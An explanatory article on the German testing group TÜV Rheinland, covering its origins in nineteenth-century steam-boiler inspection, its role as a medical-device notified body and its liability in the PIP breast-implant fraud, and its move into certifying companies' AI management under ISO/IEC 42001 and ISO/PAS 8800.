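# TÜV Rheinland: from steam-boiler inspection to AI certification

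## How did a boiler-inspection association become a global testing company?

TÜV Rheinland is a German group, based in Cologne, that tests, inspects and certifies products, machinery, vehicles and organisations. According to TÜV Rheinland (2026), it has more than 29,000 employees at 500 sites in about 50 countries. It examines cars, lifts, toys, solar modules and medical devices, and since mid-2025 it has also certified how companies manage artificial intelligence. TÜV stands for *Technischer Überwachungsverein*, "technical inspection association". The group grew out of one such association, which textile manufacturers in what is now Wuppertal set up in 1872 because steam boilers kept exploding.

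This work is called conformity assessment, which means checking whether a product, process, organisation or person meets stated requirements. Testing means measuring the properties of a sample by a fixed procedure, usually in a laboratory. Inspection means examining a particular item, often where it stands, as in the regular check of a lift, and it relies more on the inspector's judgement. Certification is a third party's written statement, after an assessment, that something meets stated requirements. It can cover a product or the way an organisation runs its processes, which is called management-system certification. A factory can therefore hold a certificate for its quality system even if the certifier has never tested its products. Accreditation is an official body's confirmation that a certifier or laboratory is competent for a defined scope. In Germany, the national accreditation body,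 DAkkS, grants it.

TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD, TÜV NORD and several smaller TÜV companies are separate businesses that compete for the same customers, although Germans often talk of "the TÜV" as if it were a single inspectorate, usually meaning the periodic roadworthiness check on a car. TÜV SÜD is larger than TÜV Rheinland, with revenue of more than €3.6 billion according to its *Geschäftsbericht 2025*. The two agreed to merge in 2008 but dropped the plan within months over competition-law concerns. The TÜV companies share a protected name, origins in boiler inspection, and a trade association in Berlin, the TÜV-Verband, which represents them to governments and the public. Michael Fübi, TÜV Rheinland's chief executive, took over the association's rotating chairmanship in June 2024.

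### Why factory owners hired their own inspectors

Steam power spread fast in western Germany, from 651 steam engines in the Rhineland and Westphalia in 1849 to 11,706 twenty-five years later, according to TÜV NORD's *A brief history of the steam engine*. Factories put their boilers close to the workforce because short pipes lost less heat and drive belts had a limited reach. As a result, boiler explosions tended to kill people. Bad maintenance, design flaws and excessive pressure all caused explosions. So did lack of water, which let the boiler walls overheat and crack. The pressure then dropped suddenly, and the remaining water flashed into steam.

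Prussia, which governed the Rhineland, already had boiler inspectors. A law of May 1856 required recurring examinations, and owners had to admit the inspector and pay his fee. The scheme's weakness, as Poerschke (1911) explained in *Die Entwicklung der Gewerbeaufsicht in Deutschland*, was that it covered only external examinations. The inspector could check the boiler's safety devices while it was running, and nobody had to shut it down and climb inside. The inspectors were royal district building officials, most of whom, by TÜV NORD's account, lacked the specialist knowledge for the work. In some places boiler owners formed associations to provide the internal examinations that the state left out.

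Mannheim, in the neighbouring state of Baden, had the first German association of this kind. Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV* recounts that a boiler exploded in a brewery there in January 1865, and that boiler operators founded a society for voluntary regular inspection, on an English model, on 6 January 1866. The model was the Manchester Steam Users' Association of 1855, whose engineers inspected members' boilers. By 1872 the Mannheim society had mainly shown that factory owners would pay for a shared staff of engineers and let them inspect their boilers, though no law required it. Six years was a short time to prove anything about accident rates.

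The manufacturers of Elberfeld and Barmen followed on 31 October 1872 with a *Verein zur Überwachung der Dampfkessel*, a steam-boiler monitoring association. TÜV Rheinland's *History* gives one motive, to reduce accidents by having independent engineers check the boilers. The founders probably also wanted to choose their own inspectors. *German technical associations between science, industry, and the state, 1860-1914* (Lundgreen, 1980) dates to that same year Prussia's decision to accept the associations' engineers as an alternative to its own officials, though DW's *150 years of keeping Germans safe* says the exemption for members began in 1871. Owners had to pay for inspections either way, but they could now pay an association engineer who knew boilers instead of a building official who often did not. It is hard to tell how much this mattered to the founders.

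Over the next three decades, inspection by the associations went from an alternative to the rule. In 1884 Rudolf Weinlig, technical director of the largest Prussian association, persuaded Bismarck that the associations should also grant operating permits and test new boilers after commissioning. According to TÜV NORD, their legal authority extended to non-members' boilers from 1 April 1900. Lundgreen describes the result as a new monopoly, in which anyone who needed a boiler inspected had to use an association. Private associations financed by boiler owners now did a job that had belonged to civil servants.

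Other private experts besides the associations' engineers also gained public authority. Prussia had once prescribed the thickness of boiler walls by formula. The professional societies of engineers and ironmasters attacked this as petty and inefficient, and the government then required only a pressure test of the finished boiler. Explosions continued, and the societies reversed themselves. With the plate and boiler manufacturers, they drew up rules at least as detailed as the old ones: the Würzburg norms of 1881 for testing boiler materials and the Hamburg norms of 1885 for calculating plate strength. In 1908 the state formally recognised rules of this kind and let a standing committee with a majority of engineers write them. Lundgreen thought it all too plausible that strong economic interests had influenced such decisions, but knew of no study that had traced them.

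### Did inspection cause the fall in explosions?

TÜV Rheinland is sure that the associations' inspections prevented accidents. It reports that Germany had 60,000 steam boilers and 18 explosions in 1879, and 140,000 boilers and 14 explosions twenty years later. The rate fell from 3 explosions per 10,000 boilers to 1. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because 140,000 boilers would have produced about 42 explosions at the 1879 rate.

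Starting the comparison in 1879 makes the decline look somewhat larger. TÜV NORD cites early statistics of more than 200 explosions in the German Empire from 1877 to 1890, with nearly 200 dead. If the total was only a little over 200, that is about 14 or 15 a year, and 1879 was worse than most years. With 14 or 15 explosions among 60,000 boilers, the initial rate would have been nearer 2.4 per 10,000, and there would still have been a decline.

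Its cause is much harder to establish, since several other things changed in the same twenty years:

- The Würzburg and Hamburg norms came into use, so that newer boilers should have had better plate and thicker walls, whoever inspected them.
- Stokers learned their trade. Untrained men had blocked safety valves and let boilers run low on water, and factory owners saw little point in courses until a contest in 1885 in which trained stokers raised the same steam with half the coal.
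- From 1884 employers had to belong to accident insurance associations under government regulation. *Incentives that saved lives*, a study of these bodies up to 1914, credits that regulation with preventing deaths at work.

Some of this is still to the credit of the boiler associations, which ran many of the stokers' courses, but it is not evidence for inspection itself. The national totals also do not separate the boilers that the associations inspected from the rest. TÜV NORD counts 28 associations, with 273 engineers, monitoring 89,000 boilers in about 1900. If the company's figure of 140,000 covers the same sorts of boiler, more than a third of German boilers would have been outside the associations' care.

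A better test would compare members' boilers with state-inspected ones in the same place and years. TÜV NORD makes a loosely similar comparison, claiming that the Manchester association brought accidents down to a tenth of the level under Prussia's state inspectors, but the two countries had different boilers and kept records differently. Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, gives 104 recorded explosions for the 1840s, 248 for the 1850s and 483 for the 1860s, and accepts that better recording and wider use of steam account for part of the increase. The British total nearly doubled in the first full decade after the Manchester association began work, but because the association inspected only its members' boilers, the national count reveals little about how safe those boilers were.

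The most direct evidence that inspection helped comes from Magdeburg. Under Weinlig's inspections, the share of boilers with external damage reportedly fell from 60 to 20 percent between 1871 and 1873, and the share with internal dangers from 30 to 16 percent. Two years is too short for a new generation of boilers to explain the change, and the norms did not yet exist. The figures come from a successor of the association that produced them, but they make it likely that inspection did some good. How much of the later national decline it explains is unknown. Explosions continued for decades, and DW shows wrecked factories at Eschweiler in 1881 and Nuremberg in 1916.

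### From the Rhineland association to TÜV Rheinland

Associations like the one in Elberfeld and Barmen soon formed in Koblenz, Aachen and Mönchengladbach. According to TÜV Rheinland, 80 boiler operators formed a Rhineland association for the Cologne and Düsseldorf area in 1877. It apparently did not absorb every local body, since Landesarchiv Nordrhein-Westfalen has a government file on the Mönchengladbach association, *Verein zur Überwachung der Dampfkessel zu Mönchengladbach, Bd. 4*, that runs from 1901 to 1906. In April 1909 the Rhineland association split into one part for Düsseldorf and Essen and one for Cologne, though the company's own chronology omits this. TÜV Rheinland comes from the Cologne part.

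By then the engineers were also inspecting lifts, pressure vessels, power plants and fuel tanks. The authorities wanted independent checks on these hazards, and the associations already had the staff to do them. The company dates its first motor vehicle inspections to 1904, while other accounts say 1900. The company may count from 1904 because a Prussian decree of September 1903 recommended the associations' experts as driving examiners.

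The Nazi regime put the associations under central state control and in 1936 gave them the name TÜV, which they still use. The Cologne association became TÜV Köln. In 1940 TÜV Köln lost responsibility for driving tests to engineers of the Nazi party's motor corps, and it did not regain it until 1950. The associations returned to self-government after the war. In 1962 TÜV Köln, with 600 employees at six locations, changed its name to TÜV Rheinland e.V. The letters e.V. mark a registered association, which has members and no shareholders.

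A registered association is poorly suited to running an international business, and in 1993 the group split in two. The association kept the tasks it performed on behalf of the state, such as inspecting cars, boilers and lifts. A new stock corporation, TÜV Rheinland AG, took over everything else, including all business abroad. The association has owned all of the corporation's shares ever since. However, the corporation now reports vehicle inspections and driving tests as part of its own business, so its accounts no longer reflect the original division of tasks.

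Mergers and purchases extended the group's territory within Germany. TÜV Berlin-Brandenburg joined in 1997 and TÜV Pfalz in 2003, and the group's owner has since been called TÜV Rheinland Berlin Brandenburg Pfalz e.V. In 2005 the group bought the Landesgewerbeanstalt, a testing institute in Bavaria, TÜV SÜD's home region. It added the vehicle-testing group FSP in 2013.

### Open markets at home, growth abroad

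While the group expanded, its protected business shrank. Legislators first opened the periodic inspection of motor vehicles to competitors. The Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health of 2002 then did the same for boilers, pressure vessels, petrol stations and lifts, which any authorised inspection body may now examine anywhere in Germany. The owner of a lift must still have it inspected but can choose who does it. TÜV Rheinland lost the monopoly that the associations had held since 1900, but it could now offer these inspections in other TÜV companies' former regions. Its competitors include firms from outside the TÜV family, such as DEKRA, which had revenue of €4.4 billion in 2025 (DEKRA, 2026).

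TÜV Rheinland had begun expanding abroad earlier, with its first foreign subsidiary in 1970. At first it followed German manufacturers into new markets. Later it served the foreign factories that supply those markets, because makers of electrical goods or toys often need test results or a certificate before they can sell in another country. The company opened a Tokyo office in 1978 and incorporated a Japanese company in 1983. Through acquisitions in 2006 and 2010 it became, by its own account, the largest technical testing provider in Brazil, and it entered information security through others in 2014. The business outside Germany brought in some 12 percent of revenue in 1993, when it had about 700 employees, and around 47 percent by the company's 150th anniversary in 2022.

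The share of revenue from outside Germany has since passed half, and was 55.1 percent in 2025, according to TÜV Rheinland's *2025 Annual Results* (2026). Total revenue that year was €2.98 billion, 9.7 percent more than the year before, and operating profit was €242 million. The company had 28,550 employees at the end of 2025, two-thirds of them abroad, and by its own count about 29,210 on 30 June 2026. Some of this growth came from buying other firms, 23 between 2022 and 2025 and four more in the first three months of 2026.

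TÜV Rheinland's *Unternehmensbericht 2025* (2026), its annual report, divides the business into four streams of fairly similar size.

| Business stream | Share of 2025 revenue | Main activities |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial Services & Cybersecurity | 28.5% | Inspecting industrial plant, supervising infrastructure projects, assessing the safety and security of control systems |
| Mobility | 27.0% | Vehicle inspections in six countries, driving tests, type approval, rail |
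| Products | 24.8% | Testing and certifying toys, furniture, electronics, solar modules and medical devices |
| People & Business Assurance | 19.7% | Management-system certification, supplier audits, training, occupational health, consulting |

Medical devices are a small entry in this table, but the company is also a notified body for them, which means a state has designated it to carry out assessments under a particular EU law. Germany is still the largest region, at €1,336.5 million. Greater China is second at €638.6 million, about a fifth of the total and more than the rest of Europe combined.

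## What does a notified body do, and what did the PIP scandal show?

Most products on the EU market never need a notified body. The maker of a desk lamp compares it with the legal requirements and answers for the result. According to BAuA's *The certification of particularly safety-relevant products by independent inspection bodies*, a guide from Germany's federal occupational safety institute, an outside certificate is obligatory only for certain products that matter especially for safety. Breast implants are among them. For a high-risk medical device the procedure runs as follows:

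1. An EU law sets the requirements and determines which devices need an outside assessment.
2. A testing company applies to the notifying authority in its country, which assesses it and designates it for a stated scope. For medical devices in Germany this is the ZLG, an office that the federal states run jointly.
3. The European Commission lists the body in its online database, NANDO, with an identification number and the tasks it may perform. As ZLG's *Notified Bodies under Regulations (EU) 2017/745 and (EU) 2017/746* sets out, publication there also brings the designation into force.
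4. The manufacturer chooses a notified body with the right scope, signs a contract with it and pays its fees.
5. The body audits the manufacturer's quality system and, for the riskiest devices, examines the design as well. If satisfied, it issues certificates, and it goes on auditing for as long as they are valid.
6. The manufacturer declares that the device meets the law and applies the CE marking, with the body's number beside it.

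The CE marking is therefore the manufacturer's declaration, even when a notified body's certificate supports it. Designation differs from accreditation, which only confirms competence. An accredited laboratory without a designation can test implants competently, but its reports do not qualify an implant for sale.

Each designation belongs to one legal entity and covers one law. TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH in Nuremberg is notified body number 0197. FDAnews' *European Commission Designates Fifth Notified Body* (2019) reported in September that the company was the fifth body designated under the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation. TÜV Rheinland announced a second designation for the company, covering in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood), before the new law on those products took effect in May 2022. The group's Italian company, number 1936, has its own designation for medical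 devices. *Notification of a Body in the framework of a technical harmonization directive*, filed by Italy's Ministero dello Sviluppo Economico, gives 2 September 2021 as the latest approval date. Team-NB, the European association of medical-device notified bodies, includes both companies in its *Member list on August 4th, 2026* (2026).

TÜV Rheinland later announced in *New Machinery Regulation* (2025), dated 11 April, that the Commission had recognised it as a notified body under the law that machine makers must follow from 20 January 2027. Strictly speaking, a member state designates notified bodies and the Commission lists them, and the group did not name the company that holds the designation. The products the regulation covers include industrial machinery, safety components and lifting equipment. It adds requirements on protection against cyberattacks and requires an outside assessment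 of safety components whose behaviour changes through machine learning. Notified bodies are designated separately for radio equipment, which has its own law, and for connected digital products, which fall under the Cyber Resilience Act.

### The fraud at Poly Implant Prothèse

Poly Implant Prothèse, or PIP, was a French breast implant manufacturer founded by Jean-Claude Mas. It engaged the Nuremberg company, then called TÜV Rheinland Product Safety, to assess its quality system, which covered how it designed, made and checked its implants. TÜV Rheinland approved the system on 22 October 1997. The EU later moved breast implants into Class III, its highest risk class, so the notified body had to examine the design too. PIP submitted its design on 25 February 2004 and received a certificate 19 days later, according to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling of France's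 highest civil court. The design file named only one filling, a silicone gel from the American manufacturer NuSil.

PIP had already been using another gel for more than a year. Criminal investigators dated the switch to October 2002, the month TÜV Rheinland renewed its approval of PIP's quality system. The substitute was an industrial-grade silicone that cost about a seventh as much as the medical grade, according to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland*.

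The fraud lasted until March 2010, when inspectors from the French health products agency found many implants filled with a gel other than NuSil's. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. Because the gel could cause inflammation and the implants tended to rupture early, the French health ministry advised women to have them removed as a precaution. Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling* estimates that up to 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries had received PIP implants, 47,000 of them in the United Kingdom. Not all of these women will have had the industrial gel. Euronews (2021) reported that Mas received a four-year prison sentence and died in 2019.

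TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP's factory 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach of the rules, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. An audit of a quality system checks whether a factory follows its own approved procedures, mostly by reading documents, questioning staff and tracing a few batches, so PIP could prepare for it. Employees hid the unapproved gel when they heard that an audit was coming, and the company removed purchases of that gel from its computer records. The auditors saw batch records and manufacturing instructions that described the approved gel.

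PIP left one trace of the fraud in its records of NuSil gel purchases, which it never falsified. The purchases fell sharply from 2002 and stopped in 2004, a year in which the company made about 20,000 silicone implants. Anyone who compared purchases with production would have had to ask what was in the implants.

### When does a notified body have to look harder?

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court held that certification was meant to get products lawfully onto the market, not to protect patients. It also considered regular announced visits sufficient where nothing had aroused suspicion. Schmitt appealed to the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil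 court, which asked the EU's top court what the device directive then in force required.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the duties of notified bodies in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), which lawyers call *Schmitt*. A notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records, but it does have a "duty to be alert". If evidence suggests that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps needed to establish whether the device can keep its certificate. Several parties had argued that these measures were optional. The judges accepted that a notified body needs some discretion, but said its obligations would be "a dead letter" if it could ignore such evidence.

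The judges held that certification is meant to protect the people who use the devices, disagreeing with the German appeal court. But they held that national law determines whether a patient can claim damages from a negligent notified body.

According to the facts before the German courts, TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced, and never inspected its business records. The Bundesgerichtshof dismissed Schmitt's appeal in June 2017 because no warning sign had been established. In February 2020, in a health insurer's case, it accepted that German device law does protect individual patients, so a notified body at fault can owe them damages. It sent that case back to the appeal court.

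Under the *Schmitt* rule, a notified body that never opens a manufacturer's purchase records will not find the evidence that would oblige it to investigate, so examining less may make it safer in court. TÜV Rheinland did not have this protection in France, because its auditors had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps of an audit.

### Ten years of French rulings

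French courts took a decade to settle whether TÜV Rheinland was at fault. The commercial court in Toulon held it liable in November 2013, in a case where about 1,600 women and half a dozen distributors sought more than €50 million, according to DW's *TÜV liable in PIP trial* (2013). The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned that judgment in July 2015. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported that hundreds of women would have to pay back damages. Many accounts of the affair end around this point, with TÜV Rheinland cleared.

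The Cour de cassation quashed the 2015 judgment in October 2018, applying *Schmitt* to PIP's purchase records. According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019), the court reasoned that because the auditors said they had checked PIP's raw-material records, they should have investigated further, and might then have seen that PIP was buying far too little NuSil gel for the number of implants it sold.

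A much larger group of women had meanwhile won in Toulon in January 2017. In February 2021 the Aix appeal court, which had cleared the company six years earlier, upheld that ruling. According to the court's press release, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), it admitted the claims of 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 others whose documents did not show that they had the certified model. In May 2021 the Paris appeal court, which had taken over the first case, also found against TÜV Rheinland, but only for the period from 1 September 2006 to 6 April 2010, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. That limit excluded several hundred of the roughly 2,500 women in the case.

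On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation made the finding of fault in the Aix case final for the Nuremberg company and for TÜV Rheinland France, whose auditors had worked on the inspections under a subcontract. The court agreed that a year without gel purchases was an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. Such a visit would have exposed the substitution, since PIP's staff hid the gel only when they knew that auditors were coming. Asking NuSil how much it had delivered would also have exposed it.

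The Aix judges had held TÜV Rheinland liable for implants from April 2001 onwards. Yet PIP switched gels only in late 2002, and the auditors could first have noticed the missing purchases at their audit of 24 to 26 November 2004. The Cour de cassation called this a contradiction and sent the rest of the case to the appeal court in Lyon. In a parallel ruling, *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), it found the Paris judges' starting date of September 2006 too late because there had been earlier warning signs. The starting date matters to claimants because, if liability begins with the audit of November 2004, a woman who received industrial gel in 2003 may get nothing from TÜV Rheinland.

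Later rulings have reached similar conclusions about fault. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite decisions of the Cour de cassation from January and June 2024 holding that the certifier can be liable for failing to make inspections that could have revealed the defect. In January 2026 the Toulon court ordered TÜV Rheinland to compensate 371 women, most of them British, with between €6,000 and €47,000 each, according to French newspaper reports that Ground News (2026) collected.

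The eventual cost is uncertain. The Aix court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). If all 13,456 women in the large Aix case received that much, the total would be about €223 million, compared with the group's operating profit of €242 million in 2025. Thirteen awards are too few for a reliable estimate, and the Lyon proceedings could reduce the number of women entitled to compensation. In 2018 a lawyer for the victims estimated €6 billion, assuming €15,000 for each of 400,000 women, most of whom have not sued.

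### Was TÜV Rheinland deceived or careless?

TÜV Rheinland says that PIP deceived it along with everyone else. Its *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) states that PIP systematically concealed all evidence of other raw materials, and that a notified body's task was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished products. The company suspended PIP's certificates when the fraud came to light in March 2010 and filed a criminal complaint. The criminal courts agreed that it was a victim of the fraud. That finding became final in 2018, as Medtech Insight's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* (2018) reported.

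The criminal and civil rulings can both be right, because the criminal courts had to decide whether PIP lied to its auditors and the civil courts whether careful auditors would have discovered the lie. The law firm CMS concluded in *French PIP/TÜV decision* that a manufacturer's fraud may be no defence for other notified bodies if a thorough inspection could have discovered it.

TÜV Rheinland also argued that comparing gel purchases with output was harder than it sounds. PIP bought many raw materials, including other NuSil products, and made several kinds of implant. A year without orders might have meant only that it was using up its stock. This argument is reasonable for a small shortfall but much weaker for 2004, when PIP bought no approved gel and made some 20,000 implants. PIP could have had enough gel in stock, but the auditors would have had to ask to find out.

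TÜV Rheinland has a stronger argument about the complaints from patients and surgeons. It told the court that from 2002 to 2007 about 0.04 percent of PIP's silicone implants were known to have ruptured, a rate similar to other makers', and that the rate rose only at the end of 2009. The Cour de cassation did not examine these figures, because the missing gel was enough to establish fault.

TÜV Rheinland's lawyers have also suggested that the company became a scapegoat because it is solvent. PIP's bankruptcy surely explains why so many women sued the certifier, but it has no bearing on whether the auditors did their job.

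### What the 2017 Regulation changed

TÜV Rheinland's chief executive, Manfred Bayerlein, called for stricter rules in a 2012 interview with the magazine *Focus*. He proposed compulsory type testing, samples from running production and inspections of products already delivered. He also wanted authorities to share what they knew with testing organisations. American regulators had refused to approve PIP's silicone implants in May 2000, but according to TÜV Rheinland nobody told the notified body.

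The first reform came in 2013, when the European Commission issued a non-binding recommendation with benchmarks for unannounced audits, noting that notified bodies differed in how they interpreted the rules and in how they behaved. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 is binding, and the PIP case heavily influenced it, according to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017).

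Under the Regulation, a notified body must make an unannounced audit at least once every five years and test samples of the product. It must also rotate its auditors, as TÜV Rheinland's *Notified Body for the New Medical Device Regulation* explained to clients. PIP used unapproved gel for nearly seven and a half years, so the five-year rule would have guaranteed at least one surprise visit, though perhaps not before 2007. The rule on Class III devices is even more relevant to PIP. Regular surveillance of these devices must include, where appropriate, a check that the quantities of material the manufacturer bought or produced match the number of finished devices, so a notified body can no longer protect itself by not examining the purchase records.

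Becoming a notified body is also harder, because experts from the Commission and other member states now join the national authority in assessing each applicant. In 2019 the Nuremberg company that had audited PIP passed this assessment, which was stricter than the one it faced in the 1990s, and it now holds a designation under rules that its own failure helped to bring about. The regulatory affairs society RAPS reported that it was only the fifth to pass and that device experts were already warning of a shortage of notified bodies.

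The manufacturer still chooses its notified body and pays it. TÜV Rheinland's *List of Standard Fees for Conformity Assessment Activities under the MDR* (2025) sets a flat €2,480 for an application and €2,410 a year for maintaining a certificate, and the assessment work costs extra. The Regulation bars a manufacturer from applying to two bodies at once for the same assessment and requires it to disclose earlier refusals, but the manufacturer can still take its next product to another body if it finds the current one too strict.

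The factory owners of 1872 also paid their own inspectors, but they stood to lose their boilers and perhaps their lives if an inspector missed a crack. With PIP's implants, patients bore the risk and had no say in choosing the auditor, while PIP gained from every audit that found no problems. The 2023 ruling on TÜV Rheinland's fault concerns negligence, not fees, but the wish to keep a client could still lead an auditor to leave questions unasked. Payment by the state or from a common fund would weaken that incentive, but it would not stop auditors from trusting the documents they are shown.

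The other remaining weakness is secrecy. The French medical journal Prescrire described an enquiry that the national medicines agency had redirected to GMED, a French notified body. GMED refused to provide anything, citing its contract with the manufacturer and its duty of confidentiality. In the PIP case, the public learned what the auditors had checked largely because criminal investigators questioned them.

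## How did TÜV Rheinland extend its certification business to AI?

TÜV Rheinland now certifies companies to two AI standards, both of which deal mainly with how a company works. In that respect, its AI certificates are more like the approval of PIP's quality system than a crash test. This is partly because the group added AI to its existing businesses in cybersecurity, functional safety and management-system certification.

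The cybersecurity business dates from 2014, when TÜV Rheinland bought firms including OpenSky, an American information-security consultancy. Its testers try to break into networks and devices, and its auditors check whether a company controls access to its data, installs updates and can recover from an attack. In factories they also examine control systems, where an intruder could operate equipment such as valves as well as steal data. Attackers can exploit machine-learning models even when the software has no programming errors. They can add manipulated examples to the training data so that a model responds wrongly to a certain input or, if they control only the input, craft an image or sentence that misleads it. A conventional penetration test, which looks for weak passwords and known software flaws, would probably miss both attacks. In the annual report for 2025, TÜV Rheinland's chief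 executive, Michael Fübi, lists demand for cybersecurity tests from customers using AI among the reasons for investing in technology and laboratories.

Functional safety is the discipline of keeping risk from malfunctioning electronic and software systems acceptably low. An assessor identifies what could go wrong, such as a press closing on a worker's hand, then works out how reliable the protective function has to be and checks whether the design achieves it. At the third of four levels in IEC 61508, the basic international standard, a continuously operating safety function must fail dangerously less than once in ten million hours. For hardware, engineers can calculate the expected rate from the failure rates of the components. Software does not wear out, so the standard prescribes how to specify, write and test it. AI required the largest additions on the software side, because nobody writes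 down the rules that a trained network follows.

Management-system certification needed the least change to cover AI. TÜV Rheinland had long audited how companies manage quality, environmental protection, occupational safety and information security. ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for managing the development and use of AI, has the same framework of policy, risk assessment, internal audit and management review. A company that already holds certificates for information security and privacy can reuse many of its procedures, and TÜV Rheinland's *Why ISO/IEC 42001 matters for your organization* offers such companies a checklist to "fast-track" ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

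### What happens in an ISO/IEC 42001 audit

The company first defines what its AI management system covers and whether it develops, provides or only uses AI. The system can cover the whole business or a single product line. TÜV Rheinland recommends that the company then get a pre-audit to find the gaps, make a plan, introduce the missing controls and run internal audits. All of this comes before the certification audit, and the company has to do most of it itself.

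The certification audit has two stages, as for other accredited management-system certificates. In the first, the auditors mainly read documents. They look for an AI policy, a method for assessing risks, and assessments of how the company's AI systems could affect people and society. They also look for a statement of which of the standard's 38 reference controls the company applies and why it leaves out the rest. If too much is missing, the second stage must be postponed.

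In the second stage, the auditors check whether people do what the documents describe. If a bank uses a model to flag suspicious payments, an auditor might ask who approved the model, where the training data came from and who handles complaints from customers whose payments it blocked. The auditor might then ask to see the file on one complaint. Auditors work from samples, so a bank with fifty models can receive a certificate even though no auditor has looked closely at most of them.

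If the auditors find a serious breach of the standard, the company has to correct it before getting the certificate. Someone outside the audit team decides whether to certify the company. The certificate is normally valid for three years. The auditors return at least once a year and carry out a full renewal audit before it expires.

The company then holds a certificate for its management system within the stated scope. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum accuracy for an AI system, so a company can conform to the standard while running a mediocre model, provided it has assessed the risks and found them acceptable by criteria it largely sets itself. TÜV Rheinland lists more reliable and safer AI systems among the standard's benefits. This is plausible, because a company that has to look for errors will find more of them, but TÜV Rheinland offers no comparison between certified and uncertified firms.

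### Which certificates are accredited?

TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced that ISMS-AC, Japan's accreditation centre for information management systems, had accredited TÜV Rheinland Japan for ISO/IEC 42001 from 14 January 2026. TÜV Rheinland Japan was the first certification body in the country to receive this accreditation. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets additional requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI.

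TÜV Rheinland Japan celebrated with a certificate ceremony and a seminar in Tokyo on 4 February. Two certified IT companies, NTT DATA Group and Uniadex, sent speakers, and TÜV Rheinland's *Building Trust in AI* (2026) implies that TÜV Rheinland Japan had certified both. If so, the audits had probably begun before the accreditation took effect. That would be normal, because accreditation bodies usually watch an applicant carry out an audit before they accredit the applicant.

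TÜV Rheinland presents the software provider Unico as a certified reference client. It also features Trully, a Mexican company that detects financial fraud, but says only that Trully "successfully implemented" the standard, which a company can do without being certified.

The Japanese accreditation covers only TÜV Rheinland Japan, not group companies in Germany or the Americas, even though their certificates carry the same name. Anyone relying on a TÜV Rheinland certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 has to check which company issued it and whether an accreditation body lists the standard in that company's scope. For a German issuer, they can check the public register of DAkkS.

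### Why car makers need more than ISO 26262

In August 2026 TÜV Rheinland carried out its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. The client was the product development and research centre of Dongfeng Motor Corporation, a Chinese state-owned car maker. The certificate covers the centre's management processes, not a vehicle or an AI model.

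The car industry already had a functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, for hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. Developers derive technical requirements from each hazard, trace every requirement to a part of the design and the code, and test that it is met. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when low sun dazzles a camera.

This tracing does not work for a neural network, because no line of code corresponds to the requirement "recognise a pedestrian". That ability lies in millions of numerical weights set during training. The usual measures of test coverage also lose their meaning. In conventional software, a tester can count how many of the program's branches the tests have run. In a typical image-recognition network, every picture goes through the same arithmetic, so testing one picture may run nearly all the code and still show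 almost nothing about how the network will handle the next.

The evidence therefore has to come from elsewhere. If the training pictures contain few people in wheelchairs, the network may overlook them even though every component works. If the same street scenes are in both the training and test data, the test results will overstate how well the network performs on new streets. A network that did well at launch can also get worse as traffic changes, for instance when electric scooters appear in cities where the developers collected no pictures of them. According to TÜV Rheinland, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to support their safety case with evidence from data sets, models, tests and monitoring in operation.

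The Dongfeng certification shows that auditors could apply the specification to one company's processes, though TÜV Rheinland presents it as proof that the specification works in practice. It will take years of driving to learn whether cars developed under those processes have fewer accidents. The group also offers product certification for safety-related vehicle systems, which would come closer to answering that question.

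### TÜV AI.Lab and the joint programme

Certifying an AI system itself requires agreed test methods, and the competing TÜV companies work together on these. In October 2023, TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV NORD, TÜV Hessen and TÜV Thüringen founded a joint venture, TÜV AI.Lab. According to TÜV SÜD, the lab turns the legal requirements for AI into measurable criteria and suitable test methods, and contributes to technical standards.

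Certifying AI is difficult partly because failure is hard to define. *KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will* (Jürgens, 2026) describes TÜV testers who drop hailstones on solar panels and drive over charging cables. Everyone can agree what a broken panel looks like, but for a system that advises people on nursing care, somebody first has to decide which wrong answers matter and how many are too many.

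The lab has also worked on criteria with organisations outside the TÜV companies. According to EUSAiR's *TÜV AI.Lab GmbH*, it is helping to develop operational requirements and compliance standards in a European project. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments* lists it as a partner in the German initiative MISSION KI, for which it is drafting a voluntary minimum quality standard for low-risk AI with PwC Germany, the electrical engineering association VDE and others.

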